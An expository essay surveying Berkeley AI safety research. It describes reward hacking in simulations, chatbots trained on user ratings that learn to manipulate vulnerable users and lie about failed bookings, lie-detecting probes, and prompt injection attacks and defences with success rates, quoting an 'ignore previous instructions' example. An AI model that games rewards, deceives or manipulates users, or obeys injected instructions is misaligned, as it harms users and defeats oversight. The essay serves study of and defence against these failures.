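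In guided cost learning, a person first moves the robot's arm through the task 25 to 30 times. The algorithm fits a rough controller to the average demonstration, and the robot tries the task itself. The algorithm then adjusts a neural network to give the demonstrations a lower cost and the robot's attempts a higher one. It uses the new cost to improve the controller slightly, the robot tries again, and the cycle repeats.

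The method assumes that people produce a movement with probability proportional to exp(−cost), which is Jeon's formula with β = 1. Calculating the probability requires dividing exp(−cost) by its sum over every movement the arm could make. Nobody can calculate that sum, so the algorithm estimates it from the robot's attempts. The estimate gets better as the robot learns to make low-cost movements, which contribute most to the sum.

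The robot put the plate in the correct slot every time, whereas an earlier IRL method never succeeded. The robot also learned to pour almonds from one cup into another, succeeding 84.7% of the time when it kept learning the cost for each new cup position, compared with 10% for the earlier method. Success fell to 34% when the researchers reused a cost the robot had already learned, because the network had learned to recognize good pouring mainly in situations close to the demonstrations.

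Finn and colleagues suggested that on such tasks one could keep the controller and discard the cost function. That makes sense given their aim, which was to build working robots without engineers having to design cost functions. It is less satisfactory for safety, where the point of learning a reward is to find out what the person wants in situations nobody has demonstrated.

### Learning from comparisons

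The paper that established deep learning from human preferences came from outside Berkeley. In "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" (2017), Paul Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a neural network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, then used its predictions as the reward. Dragan and others at Berkeley published a method for designing informative comparisons the same year, but it did not use deep networks.

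*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of comparisons that people have to make. The agent first explores without human feedback, earning reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen. This gives the teacher more varied clips to judge than random movement would. The teacher then compares pairs of clips, which the algorithm picks because the reward network's predictions about them are uncertain. The network learns from these comparisons using the same formula as in the two-clip example, and the agent trains on the rewards the network predicts. Each time the network changes, the algorithm rescores all of the agent's past experience so that the agent can keep learning from it.

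On simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE needed 1,400 comparisons to do as well as the same learning algorithm with access to the true reward. Lee and colleagues gave their version of the 2017 method up to 2,100 comparisons, and it still did worse than its own learning algorithm did with the true reward. A computer program that knew the true reward made all of these comparisons. In separate tests, the researchers made the comparisons themselves, watching one-second clips for at most an hour. They taught one simulated robot to wave a leg with 200 comparisons and another to do a backflip with 50.

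The researchers mainly wanted to reduce the human effort needed to teach agents, but they also wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on a proxy reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A simulated walker trained on a standard hand-written reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it used both. This result is encouraging, but the flaw was easy for anyone watching a clip to see. A learned reward is still a proxy, and agents can exploit it too. In the 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, one agent playing Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point.

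### More capable agents and flawed rewards

Berkeley researchers later studied reward failures in simulators and language models. Three of their main studies, from 2022 to 2024, contain no test like the one with the container of liquid and no robot that learns to get around the person stopping it. It is unclear whether Levine and Dragan's groups ever ran those experiments. One likely obstacle is that a robot that struggles with basic tasks is unlikely to find a way to exploit a flawed reward. In a talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan recalled that she didn't worry about objectives at the start of her career because "robots just didn't work". In another, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, she said that virtual agents were improving much faster than robots.

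In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. Pan was then at Caltech and the other two were at Berkeley. They used simulations of road traffic, COVID policy and blood glucose control, plus the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on them and measured how well the agents did on a separate "true" reward. To vary capability, they mostly changed the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but also tried longer training, finer control and better observations.

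True reward fell in five of the nine cases as agents became more capable, and in four of those the fall was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and its proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but it also lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

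In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so a designer could have checked the proxy in ordinary conditions and found nothing wrong. Because the changes were sudden, testing smaller agents may give little warning about larger ones. This is fairly strong evidence, at least in simulation, that a flawed reward can become more dangerous as agents become more capable.

The study by Pan and colleagues doesn't show how often real rewards fail, because the researchers designed the proxies to be flawed and chose the true rewards themselves. In the glucose simulation, larger agents protected the patient's health better but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the cost to a patient with little money. In a later Berkeley study of the same simulation, health was the true reward and the proxy put too much weight on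 cost.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

### A definition and a remedy

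*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) built on these experiments to define reward hacking more precisely. The definition starts from a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A reward function counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

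The car on the ramp fits this definition well. In normal traffic, higher speed correlates with shorter commutes, but human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, and the correlation no longer holds once the agent does. Whether an agent counts as hacking its reward also depends on the choice of base policy, since an agent that exploits a flaw but still does slightly better than a poor base policy doesn't count.

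The remedy is to train the agent on the proxy but penalise it for straying from the base policy. Let *g* be the agent's improvement over the base policy on the proxy and *G* its improvement on the true reward, both in standard deviations. Let ρ be the correlation between the two rewards, and let *D* measure how far the agent's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

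*G* ≥ (*g* − √((1 − ρ²)*D*)) / ρ

as long as the agent does nothing that the base policy would never do. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the agent improves by one standard deviation on the proxy. If *D* is 1, its true reward improves by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If *D* is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the agent could be worse than the base policy.

Companies that train chatbots on human feedback already use a similar penalty, but it compares the probabilities of individual actions, so it can miss the effect of small changes that add up. In the glucose simulation, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by this measure, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The new penalty, based on *D*, depends on where the agent ends up. It also grows much faster when the agent does something the base policy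 rarely does.

The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Proxy with usual penalty | Proxy with new penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
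| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Agents trained without a penalty hacked the proxy reward in every setting, while those trained with the new penalty always beat the base policy. In the traffic and glucose simulations, the penalty closed more than four fifths of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it closed only about a ninth. Because the penalty discourages unfamiliar behaviour, it probably helps least when the best behaviour is unfamiliar.

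The gain for the chatbot was small. When a chatbot gives a single reply, the two penalties apply to the same thing and differ only in how steeply they rise. Laidlaw and colleagues expected a larger difference for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. The results also somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers reported the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a real designer can't measure. The new penalty worked across a wider range of strengths, so choosing a strength should be easier.

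### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan, 2024) examines what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. Companies have good reasons to train on a thumbs up or thumbs down, because the data are free and satisfied users come back. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

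Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through. It also played down the risks of harmful acts users were considering and agreed with extreme political views.

The group then made the therapy test more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and behaved well with almost everyone else. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that cue. This chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree). This is the most worrying result of the three studies for Levine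 and Dragan's question about hidden failures, because an outside tester who didn't know which users to imitate would probably miss the problem.

The group tried two remedies, with disappointing results. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on the safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking test, however, the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they were sure about visiting New York in that weather. This behaviour was harder for the screening model to detect.

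When Williams and colleagues let the chatbot reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They were cautious about this finding because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

The researchers simulated all the users and designed them to reward bad behaviour. They called the test on harmful acts unrealistic, since the user always had a good experience after making the harmful choice. The study therefore shows what a chatbot can learn if a few users give such ratings, but not how many real users would give them. The group found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cited a study from the same year by Wen and others, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

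Alexander Pan moved to Berkeley for his doctorate and continued to work on these problems with Steinhardt. One of his later papers studies "in-context" reward hacking, which feedback loops can cause while a language model is in use, without further training. Another introduces LatentQA, a method for teaching language models to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. That could eventually help with hidden failures, since a monitor would not have to rely on what the model writes. Pan's 2026 dissertation, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, studies language models that act on their own in the real world and often pursue goals their operators did not intend. He now works on safety at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

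## Reliability on unfamiliar inputs, and whether it counts as safety

A machine with a sound objective can still do harm if it misinterprets its inputs. Inverse reward design kept a simulated robot off unfamiliar terrain, but was much less effective when the robot relied on a classifier trained without examples of lava. Dan Hendrycks's doctoral work at Berkeley focused on failures of this kind.

*Machine Learning Safety* (Hendrycks, 2022), a dissertation supervised by Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song, separates reliability from alignment. Reliability includes robustness, which means continuing to work when inputs change, and anomaly detection, which means noticing unusual inputs. Alignment means steering a system towards the right goal. If a self-driving car meets a stop sign covered in snow, robustness allows it to recognise the sign anyway, while good anomaly detection allows it to notice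 that the scene is unlike its training data and slow down or hand control to a person. Alignment concerns the car's goal, such as getting its passenger home safely as well as quickly.

### Withstanding change and noticing it

Without a common test, researchers could pick the kinds of image damage their own method handled best. Hendrycks and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University therefore built ImageNet-C, which applies 75 standard corruptions, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Models train only on the ordinary photographs, so the score measures how well they classify images with damage that was not in their training data. Hendrycks also helped collect ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that a common type of classifier mislabels, and classifiers with a very different design failed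 on them too.

Hendrycks began working on anomaly detection before his Berkeley doctorate, in a 2016 paper with Kevin Gimpel. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and they proposed flagging an input when the highest probability is low. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs might give a clear photo of a cat a 98% probability of "cat", but give a photo of a rhino 60% for one label and 40% for the other. An 80% cut-off would accept the cat and flag the rhino. This simple rule beat models that tried to estimate directly how likely an image was. It fails when the classifier is confident about a kind of input that wasn't in its training data, and neural networks are often overconfident.

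Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks developed with Mantas Mazeika and Dietterich, trains some of that confidence away. While the classifier learns its normal task, it also sees a varied set of other images and learns to give every label the same probability on them. If *x* is a normal image with label *y*, *x*′ is an outlier and there are *K* labels, the loss is

−log p(*y* | *x*) + λ × [−(1/*K*) Σ log p(*k* | *x*′)]

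where the sum runs over every label *k* and λ sets how much the outliers count. If the cat-and-dog classifier is 99% sure that a rhino is a cat, the term in square brackets is −(ln 0.99 + ln 0.01)/2 = 2.31. At 70% it is 0.78, and at 50% it reaches its minimum of 0.69. Training lowers the loss and so pushes the classifier towards an even split. Nobody can supply an example of every possible surprise, so the method is useful only if the caution carries over. Hendrycks found that it does: a classifier that trains with rhinos and telephones as outliers also becomes less confident about emojis and aeroplanes.

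Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand than bad weather. An attacker can make a classifier give the wrong answer by changing each pixel so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images. In a study from the dissertation, Hendrycks, Kimin Lee and Mazeika added pre-training, in which the network first trained on attacked images from a large general dataset. The table gives the percentage of images that the networks classified correctly in two standard sets of small pictures, one with 10 categories and one with 100.

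| Training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial with pre-training | 87.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 33.5 |

Pre-training raised accuracy under attack by 11.6 and 9.2 percentage points and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Removing the pre-training categories that overlapped with CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only about one point, so most of the gain did not come from having seen the same objects before. The best network still misclassified more than two fifths of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

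### From reliability to values

Hendrycks also wanted to measure whether models understand human values. His ETHICS benchmark tests how language models judge everyday situations, drawing on ideas of justice, duty, virtue, wellbeing and common sense. A model that can predict such judgments may not act on them, so his group built Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games. The researchers annotated hundreds of thousands of lines of the games' source code to mark every morally significant event. Agents playing the games estimate the reward from each action. When a separate model trained on ETHICS lowered the estimates for actions it classified as wrong, the agents did less harm.

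*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Hendrycks wrote with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Steinhardt, placed these projects in a wider agenda. It covers robustness, alignment, model monitoring (including anomaly detection) and the safety of the systems and institutions around models. The agenda gave ordinary machine learning researchers problems they could start on at once, with datasets and scores. It also made safety research depend heavily on benchmarks, and a higher score on a safety benchmark may only mean that the model is more capable.

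### Safety or general capability?

Hendrycks helped to make that objection himself. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), which he co-wrote with Alexander Pan and others, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond capability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

The group collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. During his doctorate, Hendrycks had led the creation of two of these, MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and MATH (competition problems), which both became standard measures of a language model's ability. The researchers combined the 12 scores into one number, using the weighted sum that varied most across the models. It captured about 71% of the variation among them. They then compared the models' ranking on this number with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A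 correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to be less safe. For image classifiers, they used ordinary ImageNet accuracy instead of the combined score.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognises natural photos that fool standard classifiers | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Predicts everyday moral judgments | 82.2% |
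| ANLI | Answers language questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated text designed to bypass its safeguards | −28.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Resists small deliberate changes to pixels | −41.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy test | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues counted a correlation with capability below 40% as low. About half of the benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability, including ImageNet-A and ETHICS, which Hendrycks had helped to create. The choice of measure can affect the correlation as much as the property being measured. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in language models, because the score also improves when the model is right more often.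 A measure without that component had a 20.1% correlation.

Opponents of robustness research reasonably argue that companies will pay for it anyway, since self-driving cars are not widespread because they are not robust enough. They also argue that a superintelligent system would hardly be fooled by a few altered pixels. The paper compares such attacks to poisons, because intelligent people can still be poisoned and resistance to a poison does not make a person more intelligent. Attackers also improve as defenders do. Another argument for robustness research is that agents can exploit learned rewards, so a network that scores an agent's actions must remain reliable even when the agent searches for its mistakes. The moral filter in Jiminy Cricket would need to meet the same requirement.

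Ren and colleagues call the arguments on both sides dubious and prefer to rely on the correlations. These support research on deliberate attacks, since more capable models did not resist such attacks better. They give less support to work on naturally difficult images. A high correlation there means that the property will probably improve without special effort, though it may still be important for safety.

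The correlations are also a limited guide to research because they compare different models at one time, whereas a researcher usually wants to know what a method does to a given model. The pre-training study tested this and found better resistance at almost the same ordinary accuracy. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers soon drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular, as happened in work on image corruptions. Their study leaves out anomaly detection, so it doesn't settle whether the 2016 baseline and Outlier Exposure count as safety work.

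### Explanations and real causes

A model can pass a test for the wrong reasons. Trevor Darrell's group worked on vision systems that explain their decisions in words. In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Lisa Anne Hendricks, Darrell and colleagues built a system that names a bird's species and justifies the answer in a sentence. It might say a bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. The system learned from people's descriptions of bird photographs. Training also rewarded sentences that let another classifier identify the species, so that the system would mention distinctive features rather than just any visible ones.

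That training favours a convincing sentence, whether or not the red eye affected the decision. The researchers distinguished an account of how a network reached its answer from a justification, which points to evidence consistent with the answer. They chose to produce justifications because non-experts would find them more useful. In a 2018 follow-up, Hendricks, Darrell and others noted that such systems could cite features typical of a species but missing from the photograph.

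In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Jinkyu Kim, Darrell and colleagues tried to tie explanations more closely to the car's decisions. One network predicts how a car will speed up, slow down or turn, using an attention map that weights some parts of the video more than others. A second network, trained to attend to the same places, writes the explanation. If the car stops and both networks attend to a red light, an explanation that mentions the light is more believable. It could still be wrong, because the example explanations came from people who watched the videos and suggested why the driver had acted, and because a region can receive a lot of attention without changing the prediction.

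A better test is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the decision changes. Kim and John Canny used a similar test in 2017, masking parts of the attention map to see which affected the steering. Masking can show that a region matters, but not that a written explanation mentioning it gives the right reason.

### Looking for knowledge inside a model

A language model that learns to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one that learns to please people may make false claims that they cannot check. Steinhardt's group therefore tried to identify true answers from a model's internal activity instead of its words. Their method, described in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), used no labels showing which answers were right.

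The method relies on consistency: a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?", append "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and record the model's internal activity for each. They subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" copies and all the "No" copies, so that the added word itself stands out less. A simple formula, called a probe, then turns each record into a probability of being true. If *p* is the probability for the "Yes" copy and *q* the probability for the "No" copy, training minimises

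[*p* − (1 − *q*)]² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Answering 0.5 to everything, which is consistent but uninformative, gives a loss of 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrong answers at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that the model might still represent the truth while giving false answers, although the unusual format may have caused the drop, since correct answers at the start had a similar effect on the model. Burns and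 colleagues did not test a model that was actively lying. The method also can't identify which of its two groups of answers is true, and the researchers reported whichever labelling scored better.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google made a more basic criticism in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). A probe has a loss of exactly zero if it gives *p* = 1 and *q* = 0 when a question has some yes-or-no property, such as containing the word "banana", and the reverse when it doesn't. The formula therefore can't distinguish truth from any other property that divides the questions in two. That doesn't prove that training will find the wrong property, so the group also ran experiments. They added the opinion of a character called Alice to film reviews, and the probe learned to predict whether Alice thought the review was positive instead of whether it was.

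Later work has confirmed the problem. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) calculates the probe directly, with similar accuracy and without the original method's sensitivity to random starting points, but this doesn't ensure that the probe finds the truth. A newer method, which looks for a consistent set of labels, has a related limit. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), it did no better than chance at identifying the "better" poem when "better" secretly meant that the poem mentioned the sun.

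*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested Burns's method and several others on harder data. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, nearly every method followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. Combining methods only partly helped. This is a serious problem for using such a probe as a lie detector, because people most need one when they can't check the answer themselves.

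### Defending against hidden instructions

In 2025, BAIR publicised two defences against prompt injection, a deliberate attack of the kind that greater capability alone did not seem to prevent. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The assistant receives the request and the page as one stream of text and may follow both instructions.

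*StruQ*, by Chen, Piet and colleagues, uses special markers to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, and trains the model to obey only the trusted instructions. Some training examples have extra instructions hidden in the data, and the correct response ignores them. The paper reported that simple hand-written attacks, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, succeeded less than 2% of the time. Attacks that used a computer to search for effective wording succeeded much more often.

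Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, thought that StruQ fell short because the model saw only good responses in training. They showed it a good and a bad response to the same input. In one example, the user wants a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, and the data also contains a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The good response is the function, and the bad one answers the question. Training makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one, with a method companies already use to fit chatbots to people's preferences. No human has to rate the responses, because the researchers know which instruction they hid.

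The table shows how often the strongest computer-generated attacks succeeded against two small open models.

| Defence | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 97% |
| StruQ | 27% | 45% |
| SecAlign | 1% | 8% |

SecAlign also stopped all the hand-written attacks without making the models less useful. These results were impressive because the attacks were unlike those in training, but the test was narrow. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) pointed out that the hidden instruction was always to print the word "Hacked".

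A successor, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), varied the position of the hidden instruction and trained on the model's own responses, which preserved more of its usefulness. *LocalAlign* (2026), by other researchers, then tested it on unfamiliar data. Attacks that needed no elaborate search succeeded between 44% and 56% of the time on two question-answering datasets, where the defence had run into distribution shift, but 2.5% of the time or less on a third.

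Attackers who adapt to the defence do better still. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest such attacks beat Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. The Berkeley group behind the earlier defences found that this was because Meta-SecAlign had trained only on weak attacks and because its training method kept it close to the original model, which obeys hidden instructions. SecPO instead compares the model with how the original would respond without the hidden instruction, which is possible because the researchers have the clean version of every training input. They also train the model on much stronger attacks, choosing the best of 240 attempts.

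In a test of AI agents, an attacker allowed 800 attempts at each task succeeded on 78.8% of tasks against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against the new defence. The new model was about as secure as GPT-5.5, which is at least a hundred times larger and has several defences of its own. A small model with the right training can therefore match the security of a far more capable one, which supports treating resistance to attack as a research problem in its own right. But the new defence still failed on about one task in eleven, and that figure comes from its own designers. SecAlign's first results looked just as good until others tested its successor with new data and stronger attacks.
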